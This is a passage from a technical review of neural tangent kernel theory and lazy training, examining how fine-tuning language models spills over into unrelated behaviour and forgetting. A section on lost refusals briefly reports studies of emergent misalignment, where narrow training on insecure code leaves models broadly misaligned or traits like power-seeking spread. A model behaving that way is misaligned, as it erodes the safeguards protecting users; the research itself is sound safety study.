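spillover ≥ c′ (γ‖r‖ / σ_max)²

The constants c and c′ are the same for every network, but the paper doesn't give their values, so the theorem shows how the minimum spillover scales but not how large it is for any particular model. The small-residual condition can also be very strict, because halving σ_min cuts the permitted residual by a factor of 16, and two nearly identical training examples can bring σ_min close to zero.

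These formulas set Chizat and colleagues' output multiplier α to 1. The published bound on spillover divides by α² because Awasthi and colleagues measure spillover before applying the multiplier. If we instead measure it on the multiplied output, which has to match the training targets, α cancels, so the bound does not shrink as a larger α makes the network lazier. Increasing α also relaxes the condition on the residuals, so making a network lazier can make the theorem apply to it.

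### How the proof works

The proof starts from a standard result about lazy training, which *Deep learning theory lecture notes* (Telgarsky, 2021) proves for infinitely small steps. If ‖r‖ is at most σ_min³/(24 β_S σ_max), the residuals shrink exponentially and the weights stay within 6σ_max‖r‖/σ_min² of where they began. Awasthi and colleagues adapt this result to ordinary gradient steps and add a lower bound on how far the weights move. Because Φ changes so little, its largest singular value can at most double during training, so the weights must move at least ‖r‖/(2σ_max) to reach the targets.

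Next they show that almost all of this movement stays in the original span. A gradient step can leave the span only to the extent that the tangent features have changed, and that change is proportional to how far the weights have already moved. Summed over all steps, the movement outside the span is at most a constant times β_S σ_max‖r‖²/σ_min⁴. This bound shrinks with the square of the residual, while the minimum movement shrinks only in proportion to it, so for small enough residuals at least ‖r‖/(4σ_max) of the movement must lie within the span.

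The overlap condition ensures that the part of the weight change inside the span alters the outputs. The part outside the span could cancel some of this output change, but by no more than Λ times its length. The linear approximation has a mean squared error of at most β²‖Δ‖⁴/3, which is much smaller than the squared output change, of order ‖Δ‖², when the weights move only a short distance.

Lazy training keeps the weights close to their starting values. Theorists had mostly used this constraint to prove favourable results, such as guarantees that a network can fit its data. Here the same constraint prevents training from finding weights that avoid the overlap.

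### Why penalising distance may not help

In the linearised model, gradient descent already converges to the smallest weight change that fits the data. A penalty on the size of the change can shrink it further only by fitting the data less closely.

Sometimes a model can fit a training example without changing its output on an unrelated input, but only by moving its weights further. Suppose the training example has tangent features (1, 1), the unrelated input has (1, 0), and the training output must rise by 1. Gradient descent moves the weights by (0.5, 0.5), a distance of about 0.71, and changes the unrelated output by 0.5. Moving them by (0, 1) would fit the example equally well without changing the unrelated output, but the distance is 1, so a penalty on distance from the starting weights favours the first solution.

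So the theorem doesn't show that every training method must cause spillover. Orthogonal gradient descent would find (0, 1) if it had stored the unrelated input's tangent features. But in the original example the two gradients are parallel, so every weight change that fits the training example also changes the other output by 0.5.

Something similar may happen in language models. Soligo (2025) compared narrow and broad solutions in emergent misalignment, where training on narrowly harmful data makes a model misbehave in unrelated settings. The broad solution reduced the training loss more effectively at lower parameter norms, so keeping the weights close to their starting values would do little to favour the narrow one. However, Soligo didn't measure tangent features in this comparison.

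### Experiments on artificial data

Awasthi and colleagues tested their account on a linear model and on a small non-linear model with one self-attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Self-attention is how transformers combine information from different positions in a sequence. Each input was a sequence of five vectors of 80 numbers, and a randomly generated teacher network supplied the labels.

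The researchers first trained each model on 5,000 inputs from an even mixture of two populations, A and B. They then shifted the labels of a few inputs from A, fine-tuned all the weights on those inputs for 50 steps, and measured how much the model's outputs changed on 1,000 inputs from B. They averaged each result over 40 trials.

In one family of populations, the vectors in A and B lay near two six-dimensional subspaces that shared anywhere from none to all of their directions. With 32 fine-tuning examples, complete overlap raised spillover from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in the linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model. (These figures omit the factor of one half.) A two-layer network showed a similar trend.

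The other family kept the same centre for both populations but gave B a larger variance, up to 80 times that of A according to the main text and 64 times according to the appendix. Inputs from B lay further from the fine-tuning examples on average, yet spillover increased, so distant inputs are not always safer. For the linear model, though, this result is almost automatic because the tangent features are the inputs themselves, and multiplying their variance by ten multiplies the spillover from any given weight change by ten. The experiment is less informative about populations that differ in content rather than scale.

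Awasthi and colleagues also added a penalty on squared distance from the pretrained weights. In the attention model with 100 examples, the penalty substantially reduced how far the weights moved, but spillover remained large when the subspaces overlapped strongly.

These results support the general account better than they support the theorem. The experiments used Adam, which can move the weights outside the span of the raw gradients. γ is also a problem in the 32-example runs, because it stays at about the noise level or below even when the two subspaces are identical. Apart from a little added noise, five vectors from a six-dimensional subspace can vary in only 30 directions. In the linear model, the tangent features of 32 examples span more than 30 directions, so their span always includes a direction that affects B only through the noise.

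Awasthi and colleagues report that spillover still tracked their measured overlap, and they acknowledge that sensitivity in the worst direction can be tiny even when the average sensitivity is not. The average sensitivity probably explains the 32-example results in the linear model better than the worst direction does. The trend also appeared with 8 and 16 examples, where there are enough directions to avoid this problem.

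### Weight distance as a predictor

*Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, 2018) measured how well distance in weight space predicts changes in behaviour, using an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. A weight change of a given size generally altered the outputs more early in training than later. From one pass over the data to the next, larger weight changes even went with smaller output changes for most of training. However, total distance from the starting weights, which a fine-tuning penalty usually limits, did increase together with total output change.

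Benjamin and colleagues proposed penalising changes in the outputs on stored old examples instead. On eight versions of Permuted MNIST, with 1,024 stored examples, this preserved performance on the first task better than EWC, but not better than synaptic intelligence, which also penalises changes to each weight according to its estimated importance. A penalty in weight space can therefore work reasonably well if it penalises changes in some directions more than others.

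In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared possible predictors of forgetting. They trained a small network to recognise clothing and to classify digits as odd or even, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone in different ways. Three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting. KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, explained 96% when they computed it between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on the digits. It explained 71% in their language model experiments.

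This fits the lower bound fairly well. If the old and new tasks stay the same, their initial overlap does too, so spillover depends mainly on how far the outputs on the new data move. But the relationship may not be reliable in larger models. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Greater KL divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another. Each correlation used only six data points, so this is weak evidence either way.

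### Can the bound explain lost refusals?

Awasthi and colleagues call tangent-space overlap a plausible explanation for emergent misalignment, but they tested no language models and say the explanation needs more detailed empirical study.

Even if language model fine-tuning is lazy, the bound may be too weak to explain the loss of refusals. Because γ is a minimum, adding examples can lower it but not raise it. Suppose two training examples have tangent features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the unrelated input has (0.5, 0). The second weight has no effect on the unrelated output, so γ is zero. If only the first example has a residual, the spillover is 0.125, but the bound is zero.

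If the evaluation population is the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used, and the output is the refusal margin, the 330 margins can respond to at most 330 independent directions in weight space. Once the fine-tuning data contribute more than 330 independent tangent features, some direction in their span must leave every margin unchanged, so γ is zero. The 1,600 Alpaca examples in Cao and colleagues' runs would probably exceed this limit even with one output per example, and a language model has an output for every vocabulary token at every position. The bound therefore can't show that this training must weaken refusals. The drift formula might still predict the loss of refusals, because it uses the actual residuals instead of allowing for the worst possible ones.

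The restriction to squared error is less serious, at least in the linearised model. Replacing ‖r‖ with the actual change in the outputs on the training examples makes the linear bound hold for any differentiable loss and any stopping point under plain gradient descent. The non-linear theorem, however, relies on squared error to control its approximation errors.

There is some evidence of gradient overlap in language models. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen and a Mistral model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They compared the gradients of insecure and secure code examples with those of the models' harmful answers. The gradient of a randomly chosen insecure example was more similar to those of the harmful answers than the gradient of a randomly chosen secure one 60% of the time for Qwen and 87% for Mistral. However,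 both figures cover only the last four transformer blocks and were measured after the misalignment had appeared. A kernel prediction would have to use gradients from before the fine-tuning.

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured spillover between 24 traits, such as power-seeking and cooperation, by strengthening one trait at a time in three language models and recording the changes in the others. The effects of instructing a model to show a trait, which changes no weights, predicted the spillover from fine-tuning it on that trait with a rank correlation of 0.58. Some of the spillover therefore seems to reflect connections between traits that the original model already had. The original model's tangent features might also capture those connections, but Hunter and colleagues didn't test kernel overlap as a predictor.

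## How kernel-like language model fine-tuning is

The kernel formulas for forgetting assume that tangent features stay nearly fixed during fine-tuning. In tests on language models, this assumption holds fairly well for some tasks and badly for others. Most of these tests involve classification or short answers, so they are weaker evidence about fine-tuning a chat model on open-ended instructions.

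### Two conditions for kernel behaviour

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) ran an early broad test in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They wanted to know why a model with more than 100 million weights doesn't overfit when it is fine-tuned on a few dozen examples. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) had found that regression with the empirical NTK of a pretrained image network came within 6 percentage points of real fine-tuning on several image recognition tasks. If the same were true of language models, kernel regression theory could explain their fine-tuning too.

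Malladi and colleagues say that training shows kernel behaviour if it meets two conditions. Writing φ_t(x) for the tangent features of input x after step t, these are

linearisation: f(x; w_t) − f(x; w_(t−1)) ≈ φ_(t−1)(x) · (w_t − w_(t−1))

fixed features: φ_t(x) ≈ φ_0(x)

The first condition concerns a single step, and any smooth network meets it if the learning rate is small enough, even one that is learning new features. The second is more demanding because it requires the same tangent features to describe every step. If both hold closely enough, the steps add up to the linearised model, and training is lazy.

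### A kernel for Adam

The ordinary NTK describes plain gradient descent, but most language model training uses Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradient has recently been. Early in training, with a small learning rate, the recent gradients are all close to the present one. The division then removes the gradient's size and leaves little more than its sign. Malladi and colleagues therefore approximate early Adam by sign descent, which moves every weight up or down by the same amount η. For one training example x′ with residual r, they derive

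change in f(x) ≈ η sign(r) K_sign(x, x′), where K_sign(x, x′) = φ(x) · sign(φ(x′))

The sign function applies to each tangent feature separately.

This kernel can be nonzero for inputs whose ordinary kernel is zero. In an earlier example, an old input had tangent features (2, 1) and a new one had (1, −2), so their ordinary kernel was zero. But the signs of the new input's features are (1, −1), so the sign-gradient kernel is 1, and a step on the new input with learning rate 0.01 and a positive residual raises the old output by 0.01. The kernel is also asymmetric, since a positive-residual step on the old input at the same learning rate would lower the new output by 0.01.

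Under sign descent on a single example, the size of the update also doesn't depend on the size of the residual, so an answer the model already predicts with near certainty moves the weights as far as one it gets badly wrong. This effect is weaker in real training. In a batch, examples with large residuals still have the most influence on the sign of the combined gradient, and Adam takes smaller steps when the gradients shrink relative to their recent size.

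In the experiments, sign descent worked about as well as Adam. On SST-2, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, sign descent reached 87.6% accuracy with 16 examples per class, and Adam reached 88.3%. However, the derivation covers only early training. Malladi and colleagues cite Littwin and Yang's result that no kernel can describe Adam in general, for example late in training, when batches are large.

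### A theorem for tasks the model nearly solves

Jacot and colleagues' theorems assume random initial weights, so they don't cover pretrained models. Malladi and colleagues proved a version that does, for tasks they call natural. A task is natural if the pretrained model's residual on every example, measured before fine-tuning, shrinks to zero as the model becomes wider. Fine-tuning on such a task meets both conditions in the limit of infinite width.

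The proof also requires that the network's outputs stay bounded and the network remain trainable as its width grows. It relies on Tensor Programs, a framework that covers transformers and describes how the quantities inside a network scale with its width.

The reason is much the same as in Chizat and colleagues' criterion for lazy training, which is easier to meet if the starting outputs are close to the targets. Under sign descent, small residuals alone don't make the steps small, so the theorem also assumes that the fine-tuning learning rate is lower than the pretraining rate, in proportion to the largest residual.

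There is little evidence that real tasks are natural in this sense. Malladi and colleagues compared the average size of the residual in two pretrained models, RoBERTa-base and the wider RoBERTa-large, on nine tasks. The average was smaller in the wider model on four tasks, larger on three and the same on two, including SST-2, where it was 0.32. The comparison is a weak test of the assumption, because RoBERTa-large is only a third wider and also has more layers. Still, the averages ranged from about 0.25 to 0.56, which is not close to zero.

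The assumption also suits classification better than conversation. A film review usually has one correct label, so a better model can become almost certain of it. An answer in the Alpaca instruction data could begin in many acceptable ways, and even an ideal model would have to divide its probability among them. If its probabilities were accurate, its residuals would average out over many examples, but they would not vanish on individual tokens. The theorem needs the residual to vanish on every example, so it can't apply directly to such data. Fine-tuning on instructions could still be lazy for other reasons, such as small steps or short runs.

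### Fourteen classification tasks

Malladi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-weight model that fills in missing words, on 14 tasks, including judging sentiment, sorting questions by type and deciding whether one sentence implies another. They turned each task into a blank for the model to fill. After a film review, for example, they added "It was" and a blank, and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". They trained on 16 or 64 examples per class and repeated each experiment with five random samples of the data.

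They checked for kernel behaviour in three ways, with thresholds set by hand. First, they ran a kernel regression with the starting tangent features and counted a task as solved if the regression reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Next, they put the fine-tuned weights into the linearised model, which had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Finally, they computed the kernel before and after fine-tuning and required its entries to change by less than twice their starting size on average.

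The kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and fine-tuning showed kernel behaviour on 8 of those 12. On the other four, the initial tangent features were good enough to learn the task, but ordinary fine-tuning did not stay close to the kernel description. The table gives percentage accuracy on six tasks, with plain gradient descent and 16 examples per class. The last column gives the kernel's improvement as a share of the improvement from fine-tuning.

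| Task | Before training | Kernel | Fine-tuned | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 79.0 | 88.3 | 89.0 | 93% |
| CR (customer reviews) | 86.2 | 93.2 | 93.3 | 99% |
| RTE (implication, two answers) | 53.1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 100% |
| MPQA (opinions in short phrases) | 68.2 | 76.4 | 83.3 | 54% |
| TREC (six question types) | 27.4 | 56.0 | 80.3 | 54% |
| MNLI (implication, three answers) | 48.1 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 44% |

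The contrast between SST-2 and TREC fits the theorem. RoBERTa-base could already classify most of SST-2's film reviews correctly, but it had to learn most of what it needed for TREC. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the TREC prompt, which is little more than a colon, doesn't indicate the task clearly enough.

The two implication tasks fit less well. On MNLI, the model started well above the one-third accuracy of random guessing, but the kernel did poorly. On RTE, the model started close to chance, and the kernel matched fine-tuning exactly. That match isn't very informative, because fine-tuning added only 7 points and results varied by about 5 points between samples. Malladi and colleagues regard the results on the implication tasks as an open puzzle.

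Adding data did not consistently narrow the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning. With 512 examples per class, the gap narrowed from 24 points to 9 on TREC, widened from 6 points to 11 on MNLI, and stayed at about one point on SST-2.

The thresholds are easy to meet. On the customer reviews, the model's accuracy before training was already 92% of its fine-tuned accuracy, so it would have passed the first check without learning anything. The third check allows the average kernel entry to change by almost twice its size, enough to reverse its sign. On SST-2, one of the clearest cases of kernel behaviour, the entries changed by 39% on average with 16 examples per class and by 66% with 64. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds for ease of presentation and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

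The linear approximation fails more clearly on MNLI. After training with Adam on 16 examples per class, the fine-tuned model answered 56.8% of questions correctly. The linearised model with the same weights answered only 43.6% correctly, below the 48.1% before training. A first-order calculation would therefore have predicted that this training lowered accuracy, when it actually raised it. On SST-2, the fine-tuned model scored 88.3% and the linearised one 87.5%.

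Two models with similar accuracy can behave differently. On SST-2, the fine-tuned model misclassified 11.0% of the reviews and the kernel 11.7%. If they made their mistakes on entirely different reviews, they would disagree on 22.7% of the full set. A useful theory of forgetting has to predict how individual outputs change. Hidekel and Raviv compared individual outputs for small image networks, but Malladi and colleagues compared only overall performance.

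### Prompts and learning rates

Whether fine-tuning is lazy depends on the set-up as well as the model and the data. When Malladi and colleagues removed the words "It was" from the SST-2 prompt and left only the blank, ordinary fine-tuning lost about 1 point of accuracy and the kernel lost 10. They also tried the older approach of training a new classification layer on top of the model instead of using a prompt. With 16 examples per class, fine-tuning then reached 79.7% on SST-2 and the kernel reached 62.3%. A customer who fine-tunes a chat model normally keeps its output layer and conversation format, which is closer to the version with a prompt.

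Whether fine-tuning is kernel-like also depends on the learning rate. On AG News, a collection of news stories to sort by topic, the kernel consistently solved the task, but fine-tuning with Adam did not show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues think this is because they searched for the most accurate settings and so chose a learning rate high enough to take the model out of the lazy regime. They think a very small learning rate would also have solved the task. Kim and colleagues greatly reduced the loss of safety in Llama-2-7B-Chat by adjusting the learning rate and similar settings. A kernel account might therefore be accurate for a run with a low learning rate but fail for a run with a higher one on the same data.

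### What the kernel implies about LoRA

Malladi and colleagues also used the kernel to explain why LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product BA of two much smaller trainable matrices. In the version they analyse, B starts with random entries and A starts at zero, so the product is zero and the model's behaviour is initially unchanged. If G is the gradient of the output with respect to W, then

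gradient with respect to A = BᵀG

gradient with respect to B = 0

LoRA's tangent features are a random projection of those of full fine-tuning. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection approximately preserves inner products if it keeps enough dimensions. So at a high enough rank, LoRA's kernel is close to that of full fine-tuning, and if full fine-tuning is lazy, LoRA is too. In tests with plain gradient descent, the two methods performed similarly on several tasks.

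The same reasoning applies to the kernel between old and new inputs. It implies that LoRA would cause about as much drift as full fine-tuning for a given amount of learning, so training fewer weights would not in itself protect old behaviour.

In practice, LoRA's kernel is likely to differ from that of full fine-tuning. LoRA runs often use a rank of about 8. At that rank, the typical error in the inner product of two gradients for a single weight matrix can be more than a third of the product of their lengths, though errors in different matrices are independent and partly cancel. Many users also apply LoRA to only some of the matrices, so it approximates only those matrices' contribution to the kernel. Once A moves away from zero, B also receives gradients, which adds a second part to the kernel.

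The choice of optimiser is also a problem. A random projection preserves inner products but not the signs of individual entries, so the argument doesn't carry over to the sign-gradient kernel. Malladi and colleagues consider the theorem meaningful only for plain gradient descent with a prompt, whereas LoRA runs usually use a form of Adam.

### Making fine-tuning lazier

Instead of asking whether ordinary fine-tuning is lazy, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty to make it so. They minimise

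Σ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)² + (λ/2) ‖w − w₀‖²

where λ sets the strength of the pull towards the starting weights. Let L be the most that a unit weight change can alter the training outputs near the start, and let r₀ be the starting residuals. After training for time t, the weights satisfy

‖w_t − w₀‖ ≤ 2L ‖r₀‖ (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

Without a penalty, the last factor becomes t and the bound grows throughout training, whereas a penalty keeps the bound from exceeding 2L‖r₀‖/λ.

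They then bound the gap between the network's outputs and those of the linearised model. If L′ limits how quickly the tangent features change as the weights move,

gap ≤ 2L² ‖r₀‖ (1 + 4L′‖r₀‖/λ) × (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

This bound is less helpful than the first. It keeps growing with time, even though the weights can't move beyond a fixed distance, and it stays above zero even for an exactly linear network, where L′ is zero. This is because the linearised model in the proof is trained without the penalty, so part of the bound measures how far the penalty holds the network back rather than how non-linear the network is. As λ increases, the part due to changing features shrinks and the part due to the penalty grows, so a stronger penalty doesn't always give a tighter bound.

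The experiments used LoRA on RoBERTa-base. Unlike the theory, they used cross-entropy and a version of Adam, and applied the penalty only where moving back towards the starting weights would also reduce the training loss. The table shows SST-2 results for a selection of penalties. KL divergence here compares the predictions of the fine-tuned and linearised models.

| Penalty λ | Distance moved | Output gap | KL divergence | Accuracy (%) |
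|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.519 | 2.791 | 0.540 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.589 | 3.397 | 0.578 | 92.4 |
| 1 | 0.520 | 3.217 | 0.545 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 0.336 | 2.303 | 0.433 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.292 | 1.712 | 0.320 | 89.3 |

The weights moved less with every increase in the penalty, but the gap between the network's outputs and those of its linearised version rose before it fell. With λ at 1, the weights moved about a fifth as far as without a penalty, yet the gap was larger. It dropped below its unpenalised level only when λ reached 5. These measurements come from one point in training, so some of the variation may be noise. Even so, they suggest that a small weight change is not reliable evidence that training is lazy.

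On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the gap fell from 1.47 without a penalty to 1.06 with the strongest one, though the decline was again uneven. The strongest penalty also cut accuracy from 79.7% to 74.6%. Milder penalties left accuracy about the same on both datasets.

Without a penalty, the network's predictions on SST-2 seem to have differed considerably from those of its linearised version. If the KL divergence of 0.54 is an average per review in nats, it is as large as the divergence between a model that gives a label 99% probability and one that gives it 55%.

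Despite the paper's title, these results show that a penalty can make fine-tuning lazier, not that fine-tuning is ordinarily lazy. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues say their linearity analysis covers only the penalised version. They believe ordinary fine-tuning may sometimes have a similar effect built in, but leave that question to future work.

They also tried to use the kernel to predict performance before training. They computed its condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest after adding a small constant to both, from 32 examples per dataset. For Yelp reviews this took about 4 minutes, compared with nearly 13 hours for fine-tuning. When they trained the same set of LoRA weights on each dataset, accuracy reached 89.5% on IMDb film reviews, where the condition number was about 10, and 73.3% on CoLA, where it was 2,320.

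That comparison involves only four datasets, which may simply differ in difficulty. Within a dataset, the condition number was a poor guide to which layers to train. On IMDb, training two different sets of weights gave almost identical accuracy, although their condition numbers were about 10 and 5,899. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues attribute such mismatches to adding the same constant for sets of weights that differ in kind and number. The test also concerned how well a model learns the new task, rather than how its old outputs drift.

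### Measurements on Llama 3-8B

RoBERTa-base is much smaller than current chat models. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) tested the kernel assumptions on Meta's Llama 3-8B, which has about 64 times as many weights as RoBERTa-base. They mainly wanted to save memory by sending gradients through only some of the token positions in each training text, and they used kernel theory to choose the positions.

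They first measured how far the weights moved in fine-tuning on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The average change was under 0.8% of the starting size for the whole model and at most about 1.1% in any group of weights. The matrices that carry content through the attention layers changed most, by about 1%, while those that determine which tokens attend to each other changed by 0.2% to 0.5%.

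Kowsher and Chen note that this is only indirect evidence, because a small weight change can still alter the kernel. Small weight changes can also come with very different amounts of forgetting. On BoolQ, full fine-tuning moved each group of weights less than 25% further than training through ten positions did. Full fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, lowered accuracy on four other benchmarks by an average of 6.6 points, while training through ten positions lowered it by only 0.1. Full fine-tuning also improved ARC-Challenge accuracy more, by 28 points compared with 22. But greater learning probably doesn't explain the extra forgetting, because training through 100 positions improved ARC-Challenge accuracy by 32 points and lowered the other scores by only 1.5. The comparison is rough because the weight changes and the forgetting were measured after fine-tuning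 on different datasets.

Their more direct test compares a kernel matrix K₀ from before fine-tuning with the matrix K₁ from afterwards:

alignment = ⟨K₀, K₁⟩ / (‖K₀‖ ‖K₁‖)

Alignment here is the cosine between two matrices, each treated as a long list of numbers. On BoolQ, the alignment was between 0.955 and 0.990 at 20 combinations of layer and token position. On ARC-Challenge, it was between 0.92 and 0.97 after the first pass through the data and hardly changed over the next three.

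If the full NTK shows the same early movement, the kernel that exists after the first pass would govern most of the run. Predicting the rest of the run would then require training through the first pass to compute that kernel.

However, these matrices are not the full NTK. Their entries are inner products of hidden states, the activations at one layer of the model. Hidden states are the tangent features of a linear output layer on top of them, but most of the weights in a language model lie deeper. For a weight matrix inside the network, the gradient at one token position combines the activation h that enters the matrix with a backward signal δ, which measures how the final output responds to what comes out. Its contribution to the kernel between two inputs is

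(h · h′) × (δ · δ′)

The alignment measurements cover only the inner products between hidden states. The backward signals depend on all the later layers, so they could change even if the hidden states did not.

Alignment can also stay high when fine-tuning removes an important distinction. Suppose two inputs have hidden states (3, 1) and (3, −1) before fine-tuning, and both have (3, 0) afterwards. The inputs are now indistinguishable at this layer, but the alignment is 0.994, higher than any value that Kowsher and Chen report, because the large component they share dominates the calculation. Subtracting the average hidden state first would reveal the change, because the second kernel would then be zero.

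This is a realistic concern for language models. Kowsher and Chen examined kernels across three models and found that the largest eigenvalue made up between 19% and 67% of the total, so a few directions contribute much of the alignment. They conclude that their measurements support a local linear approximation but do not establish exact laziness, and they use the kernel to guide the design of their method.

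### Reinforcement learning

All these experiments trained models on fixed answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own solutions to problems with checkable answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, proposed that this training is lazy. They suggested that the model keeps relying on features from pretraining, so it improves most on problems it could already partly solve.

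They tested this on language models including Qwen2.5-3B. Taking the weights w after training, they computed the linearised scores for each token,

z_lin(x) = z(x; w₀) + ∇z(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

Nguyen and colleagues converted the linearised model's scores into probabilities and measured their KL divergence from the real trained model's predictions. They report that the linearised model was often a good approximation and that the trained model's internal features changed very little.

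A smaller experiment let them control what the model had already learned. They pretrained image classifiers on handwritten digits, making some digits much rarer than others, and then rewarded correct classifications. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer a network took to learn the rare digits and the fewer of its weights changed. The starting kernel K₀ also fitted the labels y of the rare digits less well, as measured by

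fit to labels = yᵀ K₀ y / (‖K₀‖ ‖y‖²)

Slow learning and sparse weight changes are consistent with lazy training, in which a network learns slowly along directions where its kernel is small. But they could have other causes, so the direct comparison with a linearised language model is stronger evidence.

Reinforcement learning comes closer to open-ended generation than the other experiments, because the model writes whole solutions. It may also be unusually favourable to lazy training, because the model learns from text it generated itself, to which it already assigns fairly high probability. Fine-tuning on Alpaca instead trains the model on answers it did not generate. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary supervised fine-tuning is nearly lazy as well. They also suggest that a model can gradually leave the lazy regime if reinforcement learning continues long enough, so results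 for one length of training may not hold for another.

### What each measurement can detect

The studies measure different things, so one study's finding of laziness can't simply confirm another's.

| Measurement | What it detects | What it can miss | Where it was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of kernel regression | Whether the starting tangent features can learn the task | Whether fine-tuning learns it in the same way | Malladi and colleagues: classification |
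| Accuracy of the linearised model | Large failures of the first-order approximation | Output errors that leave accuracy unchanged | Malladi and colleagues: classification |
| Output gap or KL divergence | Differences between actual and linearised predictions | Large errors on a few inputs or tokens | Rahimi Afzal and colleagues: classification; Nguyen and colleagues: reasoning problems |
| Relative change in kernel entries | Changes in the kernel's size or direction | Which changes affect behaviour | Malladi and colleagues: classification |
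| Alignment of hidden-state kernels | Changes in the dominant directions | Changes in size, minor directions or backward signals | Kowsher and Chen: short answers |
| Distance moved by the weights | The size of the weight change | How strongly the outputs respond to it | Rahimi Afzal and colleagues: classification; Kowsher and Chen: short answers |

Comparing the outputs of the real and linearised models is the most relevant of these tests for forgetting, because forgetting is a change in outputs. But the average divergence between those outputs can be misleading for long texts. If the linearised model is badly wrong about one token in a 500-token answer and almost exactly right about the rest, the average will be small, even though that token could decide whether a chat model starts to refuse or comply.

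Alignment does not depend on the kernel's size, since doubling every entry leaves the cosine at 1. This hardly matters for long training with squared error, where the size cancels out of the drift formula. In a short run, a kernel twice as large produces roughly twice as much drift. If the kernel changed in size but not in direction, it could therefore still predict which way old outputs will move, but not how far.

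Malladi and colleagues, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues, and Kowsher and Chen all measured linearity or kernel change on inputs from the task they were training on. Forgetting also depends on the tangent features of old inputs, which could change while those of the new inputs stay fixed. One could test this with fairly little compute, and without building a kernel matrix, by calculating the first-order effect of the total weight change on the output for each old input and comparing it with the actual change. The test could show whether a first-order account was accurate for a given run, but it can't forecast forgetting because it requires the final weights.

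## How feature learning changes forgetting

The drift formula covers forgetting only while tangent features stay nearly fixed. To study what happens when features change, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, trained the same image networks with different amounts of feature learning. In general, networks whose features changed more also forgot more. Those with very little feature learning forgot little, but they also learned each task less well.

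### Adjusting the amount of feature learning

Graldi and colleagues divide the network's output by a number γ that depends on its width N:

f(x) = g(x) / γ, where γ = γ₀ √(N/64)

Here g(x) is the unscaled output, 64 is the width of their reference network, and γ₀ sets the degree of feature learning. Dividing by γ is the same as setting Chizat and colleagues' output multiplier α to 1/γ. Graldi and colleagues also multiply the learning rate by γ², so halving γ₀ halves the distance the weights move per step but leaves the change in output the same. Training becomes lazy as γ₀ approaches zero, and γ₀ = 1 gives full feature learning.

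Each hidden neuron's activation moves in proportion to γ/√N, where N is the network's width. In the maximal update parameterisation (μP), which is the scaling above, γ grows with √N, so the neurons move equally far at any width. In the neural tangent parameterisation, γ stays at 1, so they move less in a wider network. At a width of 4,096, the neural tangent parameterisation is the same as μP with γ₀ = √(64/4096) = 0.125.

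Differences in feature learning may explain why earlier researchers disagreed about width. Mirzadeh and colleagues found in 2022 that wider networks forget less, but Wenger and colleagues found in 2023 that this advantage disappeared with longer training. In Graldi and colleagues' experiments, added width reduced forgetting under the neural tangent parameterisation but not under μP with γ₀ = 1. They conclude that width helps only when it makes training lazier. Longer training gives the features more time to change, and in their experiments it increased forgetting and reduced the benefit of width.

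### The transition from low to high forgetting

The main experiments used Split-CIFAR10, which divides ten classes of photographs into five tasks of two classes each. The model was a residual network with a separate output layer for each task. It trained for five passes on each task, and the results are averages over five runs.

Graldi and colleagues measured feature change with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is the alignment that Kowsher and Chen used, but with the average activation subtracted first. They report 1 − CKA, so zero means no change. Their forgetting rate is the relative drop in accuracy on earlier tasks:

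forgetting rate = (best accuracy − final accuracy) / best accuracy

A fall from 100% to 80% gives a rate of 20%, and a fall from 40% to 30% gives 25%, although the second drop is smaller in percentage points.

When γ₀ was below about 0.1, features barely changed and forgetting stayed low. Above that threshold, both rose sharply. Feature change and forgetting were strongly correlated across widths and values of γ₀, with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰. Increasing the width reduced forgetting only when γ₀ was below the threshold.

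A simulation of an infinitely wide two-layer network, trained on 30 handwritten digits and then on the same digits with their pixels shuffled, showed a similar transition. It used the exact rule for how the old task's squared error changes,

rate of forgetting = − Σ r_old(t) K(x_old, x_new; t) r_new(t)

where the sum covers all pairs of old and new examples, and both the residuals r and the kernel K change with time. For a two-layer linear network, Graldi and colleagues also worked out how a little feature learning alters the lazy result:

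forgetting = F₀ + γ₀² F₂ + smaller terms

F₀ is the forgetting under lazy training. The expansion has no term proportional to γ₀, so at γ₀ = 0.1 the correction is only 0.01 F₂. This helps explain why forgetting is nearly flat at first. The expansion can't explain the sharp rise, because it holds only for small γ₀ and F₂ could have either sign.

### The cost of laziness

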